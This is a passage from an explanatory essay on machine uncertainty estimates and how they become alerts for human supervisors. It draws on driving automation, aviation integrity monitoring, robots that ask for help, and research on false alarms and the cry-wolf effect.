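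More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a problem with two regions, where all the training data comes from the first and the question is about the second. A hidden coin flip fixes the answer in the second region but has no effect on the first. The formula classes the whole 1 bit of uncertainty as epistemic, yet Young proves that no amount of further data from the first region reduces it, while a single observation from the second removes it. Similarly, a carmaker that wants its cars to be more confident on snow might gain nothing from recording another million kilometres of dry motorway, and would do better to send one car out in the snow.

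### Whether the two estimates come apart in practice

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested eighteen ways of estimating uncertainty on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Twelve of them use the entropy formula to produce separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates. For all twelve, the two estimates ranked the photographs in much the same order, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. On a display with one bar for each kind of uncertainty, the two bars would therefore mostly rise and fall together.

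Some overlap is natural, since ambiguous photographs also tend to be rare in training data. Using a related formula, Mucsányi and colleagues put the unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45 and attribute the rest to the method. de Jong and colleagues object that correlation is a poor test of separation, because good estimates of two things that occur together will also be correlated. They changed one kind of uncertainty at a time, training on 1% to 100% of the data to vary epistemic uncertainty and randomly swapping labels to add aleatoric uncertainty. A good estimate of either kind should change only when that kind does.

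For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate passed, since its correlation with the effect of swapped labels was only 0.015. The aleatoric estimate failed because it had a correlation of 0.947 with the effect of training set size, which should not affect it. In smaller tests on CIFAR-10, the aleatoric estimate tended to rise as the training set grew, although the pictures had not become more ambiguous.

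This result is better for supervisors than it looks from the raw correlations, because "unfamiliar" is the reading on which a driver would need to take over. But the experiments measured averages over whole datasets. De Jong and colleagues say that good separation there does not guarantee good separation for individual images, and a driver needs the reading to be right about the object ahead. They also found that the two estimates were much harder to separate in networks adapted from an existing one, a common shortcut. They conclude that separated estimates "are not ready to be trusted out-of-the-box".

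The evidence from medical imaging is somewhat more encouraging. Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, trained 19 combinations of methods to outline tumours and other structures in three sets of images. Epistemic uncertainty should be better at picking out unfamiliar images, and aleatoric uncertainty should better match disagreement between the doctors who labelled the images. This held for most combinations and tasks, and ensembles of five networks did especially well.

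Christensen and colleagues also describe epistemic collapse, in which the members of an ensemble make nearly the same predictions and the epistemic estimate shrinks towards zero. Total uncertainty then appears almost entirely aleatoric, whatever its real cause. Earlier work had found that this gets worse as networks get larger, which is a concern because the industry keeps building larger ones.

### Inputs unlike the training data

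An ensemble is useful on an unfamiliar road only if its members disagree there. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of ways to spot unfamiliar objects, identifies epistemic uncertainty as the kind researchers usually want for this purpose. But networks trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied ensembles of networks that process data about linked items. The members kept agreeing as the inputs shifted away from the training data and errors grew. The gain from using an ensemble stayed below 3% on a standard measure of how well predicted probabilities fit outcomes.

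Young gives two mathematical reasons why disagreement among an ensemble's members can mislead. First, some training schemes drive every member towards the same predictor, so disagreement disappears while ignorance remains. In one of Young's experiments, disagreement fell about a thousandfold although the true epistemic uncertainty had not changed. Second, when the members fit one fixed dataset exactly, which is closer to how engineers usually build ensembles, their disagreement can reflect the scale of their random starting values. An engineer could then make the system look more or less uncertain by changing that scale.

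Estimates of total uncertainty have been more reliable, at least with large training sets. When Mucsányi and colleagues corrupted the ImageNet photographs at the highest of five severity levels, the networks' accuracy fell from nearly 80% to less than 25%, but the uncertainty estimates still ranked wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones almost as well as before. On CIFAR-10, the estimates deteriorated along with accuracy. The researchers suggest that ImageNet's much wider range of images may explain the difference.

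Corrupted photographs are only mildly unfamiliar to the network, because the objects in them still belong to classes it knows. They represent the effect of a dirty lens fairly well but that of a carnival costume less well. Recognising that an image is corrupted was also harder than ranking errors. Mucsányi and colleagues scored this from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), and the weakest method scored 0.675 on moderately corrupted images. The best method had trained on corruptions of exactly that severity, and its advantage vanished one level higher. A fog detector tuned in the same way might work in the fog its engineers chose but miss thicker fog.

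### Calibration and how to measure it

From a ranking, a supervisor can learn that one moment is riskier than another but not how risky either is. To know that, the supervisor needs calibrated estimates, so that tasks given an 80% chance of success succeed about 80% of the time.

Researchers usually check this with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. Here is an invented set of 1,000 predictions.

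| Stated confidence | Predictions | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 93% | 2 points |
| 80% | 300 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 100 | 40% | 20 points |

The average error is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 20, or 6.2 percentage points. It is fairly low because most predictions are easy, but at low confidence levels, where a supervisor would most want guidance, the estimates are far too optimistic.

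If a network gives nearly every prediction the same confidence, the predictions may all fall into one bin and produce a misleadingly good score. Christensen and colleagues avoided this by choosing bin edges that put an equal share of predictions in each of 20 bins.

A confidence estimate, like a driver's trust, can be right on average and badly wrong in fog, and better bins cannot fix this. For example, a lane detector that is right 99% of the time in clear weather and 49% of the time in fog is right 98% of the time overall if 2% of its readings come from fog. If it always reports 98% confidence, its calibration error is zero. A carmaker that wanted to show its confidence signal was calibrated would have to report the error separately for fog, darkness, rain and any other condition that makes the system fail.

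Engineers can often improve calibration without retraining the network. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a separate set of examples. In tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, this greatly reduced calibration error, but it was no better than an ordinary network at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Because the constant is fitted to those examples, the correction may not hold on a very different road. With mildly corrupted images, calibration held up well on ImageNet and much less well on CIFAR-10. These results all come from photographs, and a network used on a foggy road might do better or worse.

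Experienced professionals seem to regard poor calibration as dangerous. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians about AI that would prescribe drugs by itself. They compared the safety of systems that refer cases to a person when confidence is low with that of a system that never does, on a five-point scale from much worse to much better. A system with calibrated confidence averaged 3.71 and one with uncalibrated confidence averaged 2.06, so the clinicians on average considered a system that refers cases based on unreliable confidence less safe than one that never refers them.

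### One figure for a driver with seconds to act

Even a perfect separation of the two kinds of uncertainty might be of little use to a driver. In the simulator study by Kunze and colleagues, the takeover request came 7 seconds before a collision, and drivers took just over 2 seconds to touch the steering or pedals. At 70 miles per hour, the car had covered about 70 metres by then. A driver with so little time needs to know how likely the system is to fail and what to do about it, and can find out later whether the cause was ambiguity or ignorance.

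Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) provide a theoretical basis for this view in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They argue that two categories are too few to cover everything researchers use them to describe, and that reasoning about uncertainty should start from the decision someone has to make and the losses that could follow. Uncertainty is then the loss a person should expect from the best available action.

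Suppose that braking carries a loss of 1 unit, and driving on carries a loss of 1,000 if the object is a pedestrian and 0 otherwise. With a 50% chance of a pedestrian, driving on has an expected loss of 500 in both case A and case B, so the car should brake in both. The difference between the cases starts to matter when the car can also ask someone. In case B, a person who recognised the object could prevent a needless stop half the time, reducing the loss by 0.5 units on average. But if waiting for the answer made a collision with an actual pedestrian even a tenth of a percentage point more likely, that would cancel the benefit. For a dispatcher deciding whether a delivery truck should leave, asking is often worthwhile because a few minutes' delay does very little harm.

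There is some evidence that a single good estimate of uncertainty helps people. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) reports two online experiments in which participants saw an AI's predictions with or without a calibrated uncertainty estimate for each case. People made better decisions with the estimate, though they were not driving at the same time. In the second experiment, the benefit held across several ways of presenting the estimate.

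There is much less evidence about showing people the two kinds of uncertainty separately. LaRocco and colleagues described two cases to their clinicians without naming the kinds. In one, several treatments were reasonable and the medical literature did not clearly favour any of them. In the other, the AI had seen too few similar patients. About 60% said the cases called for fundamentally different approaches, and 23% would have handled them the same way.

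For the ambiguous case, 71% wanted the AI to list the competing options and 15% wanted it to make no recommendation. For the unfamiliar case, 37% wanted the options and 47% wanted no recommendation. So the distinction made sense to most of these clinicians, although they were divided on what the AI should do in the unfamiliar case. They also stated their preferences without time pressure, most of them worked in one hospital system, and nobody measured whether they would have made better decisions.

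*Rel-A.I* (2024), a study of how people rely on language models, tried to compare the two kinds of uncertainty as expressed in words. It left the comparison to future work because "I'm certain it's..." and "It's certain it's..." differ too much in meaning for a clean test of what the study aimed to measure.

No driving experiment appears to have shown people the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The heartbeat display that Kunze and colleagues tested combined everything into one rate, so we can't credit its benefits to either kind alone. Nobody knows whether a second reading would have improved the drivers' takeovers or only given them more to look at.

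A car can use both estimates without showing both to the driver. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* describes systems that first check whether an input is too far from the training data and then how uncertain the classifier is. Either check can stop the system from answering. A driver would need only the resulting message. Engineers who later read the car's logs would want to know which check had failed, since that could help them decide whether to collect more data or fit a better camera.

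## Turning an estimate into an alert

A confidence estimate can take many values, but a takeover request is either on or off, so the designer has to choose a threshold, the estimated risk at which the system alerts the supervisor. With almost any threshold, the system will miss some failures and raise some false alarms.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory sorts the possible results into four kinds.

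| | System alerts | System stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure follows | Hit | Miss |
| No failure follows | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of failures that come with an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of failure-free periods that come with one. A driver experiences a miss, which is a failure without an alert, as a silent failure.

Suppose a lane-keeping system fails in 1 of every 1,000 one-minute periods. Its detector catches 95% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 2% of the other periods. In 100,000 periods, or about 1,670 hours of driving, there are 100 failures and 99,900 periods without one. The driver gets 95 true alerts and 1,998 false alarms, so only about 4.5% of the alerts are real.

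For half of its alerts to be real, the detector would have to cut its false alarms to 95 while still catching 95 failures. Its false-alarm rate would then be 0.095%, about one-twentieth of the original 2%.

Moving the threshold alone won't achieve this, because that also changes the number of hits. The next table assumes that the detector's risk scores follow a bell curve in both kinds of period, with averages 3.7 standard deviations apart. These assumptions produce the 95% and 2% above, shown in the second row.

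| Threshold (standard deviations above the failure-free average) | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 99 | 1 | 6,674 | 1.5% |
| 2.05 | 95 | 5 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| 2.5 | 88 | 12 | 620 | 12% |
| 3.2 | 69 | 31 | 69 | 50% |
| 3.7 | 50 | 50 | 11 | 82% |

With this detector, making half of the alerts real means missing 31 failures instead of 5. Reducing misses and false alarms at the same time requires a detector whose scores overlap less.

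Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made the same argument about collision warnings in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate will mostly give false alerts, because collisions are rare.

An alert that is usually false can still be useful. In the example, the chance of a failure in a given minute is 0.1% on average, 4.5% when the system alerts and about 0.005% when it stays silent. Whether 4.5% justifies an alert depends on the harm done by each kind of error. If the estimate is calibrated, the system should alert when the chance of failure, *p*, satisfies

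$$p > \frac{L_{\text{false alarm}}}{L_{\text{false alarm}} + L_{\text{miss}}}$$

where each *L* is the loss from that error. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should alert at any risk above 1%. This calculation treats each false alarm as equally harmful, which is too simple if drivers respond more slowly after many of them (the cry-wolf effect).

Published false-alarm rates also depend on what the researchers count as a false alarm. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish false alarms, which are random and make no sense to the driver, from unnecessary alarms, which occur when the algorithm detects a hazard but the driver does not. If a car gives an alert in thick fog and then gets through it, the alert would count as a false alarm in the table, but a driver might think it reasonable.

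The length of the period that a false-alarm rate covers also matters. A rate of 2% per minute means about one false alarm every 50 minutes, while 2% per second would mean more than one a minute. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports an alarm setting that detected 57% of the occasions when drivers disengaged the automation. At that setting, the false-alarm rate was 5.3% for short intervals and 10.0% for longer windows, but neither figure is a rate per hour of driving.

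### Protection levels in aircraft navigation

Aviation sets its threshold from a stated limit on dangerous misses. A satellite navigation receiver cannot measure its own error without its true position, but it can calculate a distance that the error is very unlikely to exceed. The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) describes how this works with EGNOS, a European service that supplements GPS. Ground stations monitor the GPS signals and calculate corrections, as well as limits on the error that could remain in the corrected signals. Geostationary satellites relay both to the aircraft.

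The receiver uses them to compute its position and two protection levels, one horizontal and one vertical, which bound the likely error. It compares each protection level with its alert limit, the largest error allowed for the current operation. If either level exceeds its limit, the service becomes unavailable for that operation.

The strictest limits in the document are for a Category I precision approach, in which the crew follows guidance down to a low height before landing. The horizontal alert limit is 40 metres, and the vertical limit is between 10 and 35 metres, depending on the procedure. The integrity risk, the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a timely warning, must not exceed 2 in 10 million per approach. The time-to-alert, the longest permitted delay between the system going out of tolerance and the warning, is 6 seconds.

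This simplified example uses invented errors and a vertical alert limit of 35 metres. On a bell curve, only about one error in 10 million is more than 5.3 standard deviations from zero, so the protection level is set at 5.3 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 4 metres, the protection level is about 21 metres and the approach can go ahead. If a solar storm raises the standard deviation to 7 metres, the protection level is about 37 metres and the service becomes unavailable. The actual error is still less than 14 metres 95% of the time, so most of these alerts would occur when the position was good enough.

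Aviation accepts such interruptions to keep dangerous missed alerts extremely rare. In October 2023, solar and geomagnetic activity made EGNOS approach guidance unavailable in parts of Europe for limited periods. The European Union reports no case of the error exceeding the alert limit without a timely warning during these or other ionospheric disturbances.

International requirements also limit the chance of an interruption to 8 in a million in any 15 seconds of an approach. EGNOS is guaranteed to keep it below 100 in a million in the core of its area, which does not meet the requirement. Authorities still allow the approaches, with extra operational precautions where needed.

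The guarantee assumes that large errors are no more common than the bell curve implies and that the monitoring can detect faults. An expert panel's report, published by the FAA, explains how the second assumption can fail in receivers that check satellites only against one another. Suppose the GPS control centre calculated every satellite's orbit using the wrong orientation of the Earth. Their signals would all be consistent with the same wrong position, and the receiver would detect no fault. Likewise, comparing the neural networks in an ensemble does not reveal a mistake they all make.

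Older receivers of this type are also designed on the assumption that only one satellite is faulty at a time. That assumption is reasonable when the alert limit is 556 metres or more, but much less safe when it is 35 metres. The panel describes a software failure in March 1993 that let errors on several satellites grow over two weeks to as much as 40 metres. The European Union leaves local authorities to control interference, including spoofing with false signals.

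This method would be hard to copy in a car. Engineers understand most sources of satellite error well, and ground stations can measure them continuously. A camera that has lost the lane in fog has no comparable outside check, and nobody has shown that its errors follow a known probability distribution, even for errors as rare as one in 10 million.

### Robots that ask for help

A robot that plans with a language model faces a similar choice between acting and asking a person. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), the user sets the success rate, and a system called KnowNo works out the threshold from examples. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

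Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. In KnowNo, a language model lists possible next steps and gives each a confidence score. KnowNo keeps the options that score above a threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

The threshold comes from calibration scenarios for which people have already marked the right answer. Here is a small invented example with 19 scenarios and a target of 80%:

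1. For each scenario, subtract the model's confidence in the right answer from 1. A high result means the model gave the right answer little credit.
2. Sort the 19 results and take the 16th lowest, because 80% of 19 + 1 is 16. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. In a new scenario, keep every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.7, or 0.3.

If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain options and the robot asks. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.85, the robot goes ahead.

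This works because the new scenario is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 20th, so it has a 16 in 20 chance of being within the limit, which is the 80% target. This assumes the scenarios are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities.

The system can meet its target even when the model's confidence is inaccurate. When Ren and colleagues replaced the original model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the system still met its target of 85% but asked for help in 86% of scenarios instead of 67%. A poor confidence score therefore takes up more of the supervisor's time.

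On the physical kitchen robot, the original model chose a correct plan 87% of the time with help and 62% of the time without it. It asked for help in 67% of scenarios, so in at least 29% of scenarios it asked when its first choice would have been right. That is a lot of unnecessary questions, but far fewer than in the driving example, because the instructions were often ambiguous and the robot often needed help.

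The robot completed 76% of the tasks, below the 85% target. The guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out. It also assumes that the language model has a correct description of the objects and that the person answers correctly, so the guarantee may not hold if the supervisor is distracted.

Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions and to drop some of these assumptions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) keeps the conformal step but trains the language model further so that the robot asks for help less often. It reports substantially fewer requests than with other training methods.

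*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) covers robots that may be unable to carry out the action they choose. The system predicts the results of several possible movements, describes each in words and has a model pick those that fit the instruction, with "none of the above" as another option. If the model picks a single movement and nothing else, the robot acts. If it picks several options, the robot asks what the person meant. If it picks only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to take control and correct its movements, and it learns from the correction.

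With a target of 85%, the system included the right options at least 85% of the time in simulation and on a physical robot, though each test set had only 40 scenarios. In a task that involved placing a cup in a bin, people had to intervene in 6% of the steps on average, compared with 16% for a system that asked for help whenever an ensemble disagreed. Yuan and colleagues point out that there can be several good ways to grasp a cup, so disagreement about the movement does not always mean the robot will fail.

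### When new situations differ from the examples

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that KnowNo's guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average across scenarios. Like a calibrated estimate, it can still fail in fog or poor light.

If those conditions became more common, even the average could fall below the target. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that the guaranteed probability falls by no more than the distance between the old and new conditions. That distance is the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and under the new ones. If it is 0.1, a guarantee of 85% becomes 75%. But an engineer rarely knows the distance in advance, especially for conditions nobody expected.

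Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, studied this problem in robot arms that follow instructions in everyday language. Their detector uses the control network's internal activity to estimate the risk that the current attempt will fail, and raises an alert when that risk passes a threshold. The threshold is based on successful attempts, so it mainly controls false alarms, whereas KnowNo's threshold controls misses. Clutter, different lighting or a reworded instruction can make SAFECAST's threshold unreliable.

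The researchers therefore added deliberately altered scenes and instructions to the examples. With one control network on a physical robot arm, this raised the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alerts that are correct, from 0.41 to 0.54. Always predicting failure would have scored higher, at 0.73, because more than half of the attempts failed. With a second control network on the same arm, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, above the 0.77 for always predicting failure.

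A system can also change its own conditions by acting on its predictions. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny (2025) describes a vehicle or robot that moves more cautiously when it is uncertain. Others nearby respond to the caution, so the earlier examples no longer represent their behaviour. Binny's remedy is to recalibrate repeatedly as behaviour changes. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also warns that updating safety margins can invalidate a guarantee calculated under the old ones. Drivers could cause a similar shift if they drove differently because of the alerts.

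### Earlier alerts are less certain

Aviation's time-to-alert allows a warning to come up to 6 seconds after the system goes out of tolerance. A car at 70 miles per hour covers nearly 190 metres in that time and may have left its lane well before the warning. The driver therefore needs to be warned some time before the failure (the lead time), so the system has to predict the failure instead of just detecting it.

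Jones's *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* describes a trade-off in the timing of collision warnings. An earlier alert gives the driver more time to identify the hazard and respond, but it is more likely to be unnecessary. The sensors may have misidentified something, or the hazard may go away without the driver doing anything.

Requiring earlier alerts can greatly increase false alarms or missed failures. Suppose the detector in the driving example had to alert ten seconds earlier, and this reduced the gap between its average scores from 3.7 standard deviations to 2.5. To keep catching 95% of failures, it would have to raise about 19,600 false alarms instead of 1,998, and fewer than 1 alert in 200 would be real. If the designer kept the false-alarm rate at 2%, the detector would catch only 67% of failures.

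*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) presented an early model that predicted failures two seconds ahead. Drivers in the simulator study by Kunze and colleagues took just over two seconds to touch the steering wheel or pedals, so such a warning would leave them no time to correct the car. Vehicle regulations set lead times for some systems.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) varied how many steps ahead a safety monitor looked. At one or two steps, it reacted too late. It wrongly rejected 1% of sound plans at one step, 8% at four, 11% at six and 2% at eight. The researchers judged four steps the best compromise. The drop at eight steps shows that a longer forecast does not always produce more false alarms, since it can reveal that a problem will resolve itself.

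Early prediction seems to be hard on real roads. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict whether a driver would take over from the automation within three seconds, using 162 hours of recordings from 150 drivers. At one false alarm per hour, the best model detected 28% of takeovers when it had data on the driver's braking and steering, so it was mostly recognising takeovers that had already begun. When it had to predict them at least a second before the driver acted, it detected no more than 2%.

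These figures measure failure prediction only indirectly, because drivers started 92.5% of the takeovers themselves and may often have had reasons unrelated to the system's competence, such as wanting to leave the motorway. Wang and colleagues also tested openpilot, a driver assistance system that estimates its own chance of disengagement. On a scale where a perfect predictor scores 1 and random guessing scored 0.12, its estimates scored 0.29. A model given the driver's inputs scored 0.77 on the same recordings, which covered only five test routes.

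A designer can also use two thresholds. A low one could trigger an early, quiet warning to look at the road, and a higher one could trigger the takeover request. False alarms at the first stage would only make the driver glance at the road, but if they were frequent, the driver could still learn to ignore the warning.

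## False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

People who have heard many false alarms trust later alarms less, even when they are true, and tend to respond more slowly or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect and usually cite Breznitz's 1984 book on the psychology of false alarms. The effect also seems to occur with public warnings. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that warnings about hazards with a high share of false alarms become less effective over time at prompting people to act in advance.

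A designer who lowers the alarm threshold to catch more failures may end up with drivers who respond to fewer of them.

### How often people respond

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave people alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the participants answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% or so answered either all of the alarms or none.

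Matching, or answering alarms at the rate they prove true, is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. If 30% of alarms are true and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, someone who ignores every alarm is right 70% of the time, while someone who answers a random 30% is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7).

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found far more people at the extremes. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing sums to order supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. They had five seconds to decide whether to rework each container and could not check whether an alarm was true. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true, and the students learned their group's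 percentage from a practice session and then from a table.

When half the alarms or fewer were true, the average response rates looked much like matching. Students whose alarms were true 10% of the time answered about 16% of them by the second half of the experiment. But individual students differed widely. Of the 35 students in those three groups, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some of them, and 3 answered practically all. When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, most students answered nearly every one.

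Ignoring the alarms made sense in this experiment. Students lost two points for either kind of mistake, and those in the groups with mostly false alarms used the time they saved to complete more orders. On the road, a missed failure is usually much worse than an unnecessary response, so even alerts that are mostly false can be worth answering. In the lane-keeping example, 4.5% of alerts were real, and a driver who answered alerts at that same rate would respond to only about 4 of the 95 real ones.

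### Compliance and reliance

Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance means taking no action while it is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. If an alarm never misses a failure, a supervisor can trust its silence however many false alarms it gives.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The student had to press a key whenever the gauge went out of range, and this fault occurred in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third had an alarm that caught all 40 faults but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed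 32 of the faults. Both imperfect alarms were therefore right in 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

False alarms reduced compliance. Students with a system prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds on average to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with a perfect alarm and 0.91 seconds for those who had to spot the same faults unaided. Misses did not slow responses to true alarms.

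False alarms also seemed to reduce reliance. Before any alert sounded, students in the false-alarm group tracked the target worse than those with the perfect alarm, which suggests they were checking the gauge unnecessarily. Dixon and colleagues suggest false alarms may be so noticeable and annoying that people conclude the whole system is unreliable.

I am not sure the experiment isolates reliance. The false-alarm-prone system sounded in 72 of 80 trials, always 5 to 12 seconds after the start, so students had good reason to look at the gauge early and prepare for the next alert. Dixon and colleagues consider a similar explanation, but point out that these students decided more slowly than the other groups.

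A later experiment avoids this problem. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler asked 60 students to look for the digit 3 in blurred images, half of which contained it. Before each image, the students saw either a red cue, meaning the digit was there, or a green cue, meaning it was not. Both cues were sometimes wrong, and the students learned after every image whether their own answer had been right.

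Compliance with red cues was about the same whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time, but reliance on green cues depended on how often red cues were right. Students used green cues when red cues were right 95% of the time, but gave them no weight when red cues were right only 75% of the time, even though green cues were still right 90% of the time. Both kinds of error were equally visible, so the effect cannot be due only to false alarms being easier to notice.

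Another explanation is that people prefer an aid whose leanings match their own. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, tested this in a simulated baggage-screening task and found no such tendency.

If false alerts make drivers less willing to rely on the system when it is silent, the harm depends on the level of automation. At Level 2, drivers have to watch the road anyway, so this doubt may do some good. At Level 3, it would deprive them of the main benefit, being able to look away. A confidence display could cause the same problem, because drivers who have seen several mistaken low readings might stop believing the high ones.

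### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic control is a good place to look for the effect outside the laboratory, because computers record both the alerts and what the aircraft do next. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may come too close together. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 such alerts from American control centres. Overall, 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%.

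Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that responses were slower at those centres. In many cases, controllers had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. A conference version of the study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, adds that aircraft came too close together no more often at facilities with more false alerts.

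This is strong evidence that false alarms do not always produce a cry-wolf effect, but the alerts were fairly accurate by the standards of the laboratory studies. Even at the worst rate, 42% of them were true. Manzey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people still responded quickly when 39% of alarms were true, and clearly slowed down only when 25% were true.

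Other estimates of false alerts are higher. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of alerts for conflicts between aircraft en route and 91% of en-route low-altitude warnings were nuisance alerts. They based these estimates partly on how long alerts lasted and whether controllers responded. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* also found that most alerts received no response, but many were very brief, so the lack of a response does not necessarily mean that controllers neglected the alert.

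In the most extreme case, from West Africa, only two of 315 conflict alerts were valid. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, had three experienced controllers review the alerts, which came from 11 months of 2023. In 229 cases the system had mistaken one aircraft for two because it failed to combine its radar track with the position the aircraft was broadcasting. Another 29 alerts involved no real aircraft.

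Diack and colleagues surveyed 26 controllers, and 73% said the false alerts increased their workload. While 27% said they suppressed the alerts, the rest said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it. None of the 315 alerts led to an incident, but only two were valid, which is too few to show whether controllers would have missed a real conflict.

Controllers probably cope because they have other information. They watch the traffic continuously, and the West African controllers also had a more reliable tool that predicted conflicts further ahead. Manzey and colleagues tested the value of such information in three further experiments by letting participants check alarms against the underlying data. Being able to check greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect, even when checking took more effort, although the result depended on how busy participants were with other tasks.

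A driver watching the road can check some alerts, for instance by seeing that the car is drifting. A warning that the system is about to lose track of the lane is much harder to check, because the driver can't see how well the camera is detecting the lane markings.

### Hospitals, cockpits and cars

Intensive care nurses can check an alarm by looking at the patient, but they may not have time to check every one. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm for 461 adults in intensive care. The recordings covered 77 beds for a month and captured more than 2.5 million alarms, according to *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*. That is over 1,000 per bed per day, including audible and visual alerts.

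*Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* reports that nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. Accuracy varied widely between the six types of alarm. Only 3.3% of alarms for ventricular bradycardia (a very slow rhythm) were true, compared with 68.7% for ventricular fibrillation, which needs immediate treatment. A nurse who trusted every type equally would trust the bradycardia alarms far too much and the fibrillation alarms far too little.

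The recordings don't measure how nurses respond to false alarms. Frequent false alarms can cause what hospital staff call alarm fatigue, which can lead them to answer late, set unsafe limits or turn alarms off. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* cites American government figures in which 237 deaths between 2002 and 2004 were attributed to neglected alarms.

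Spoofed satellite signals are a newer source of false alarms for pilots. In recent years, many airliners flying near conflict zones have picked up these signals, which give the aircraft a false position. Terrain warning systems that compare this position with a stored map can then issue a "pull up" warning when the aircraft is cruising far above any mountain. The fault can persist after the aircraft has left the area. Pilots have reported getting used to such warnings, and some crews have switched off the map-based function.

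Such reports do not show how quickly the same crews would respond to a real warning. But the crews are in a worse position than the controllers, because they can't see the ground in cloud or at night and may have only seconds to climb. Nuisance alerts can also leave a crew with no warning at all, as they did on Air Inter 148, which had no ground proximity alarm.

Drivers, too, can switch off many of the warnings that annoy them, such as lane-departure and speeding alerts. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, revised its tests for 2026 partly in response to complaints about intrusive driver assistance.

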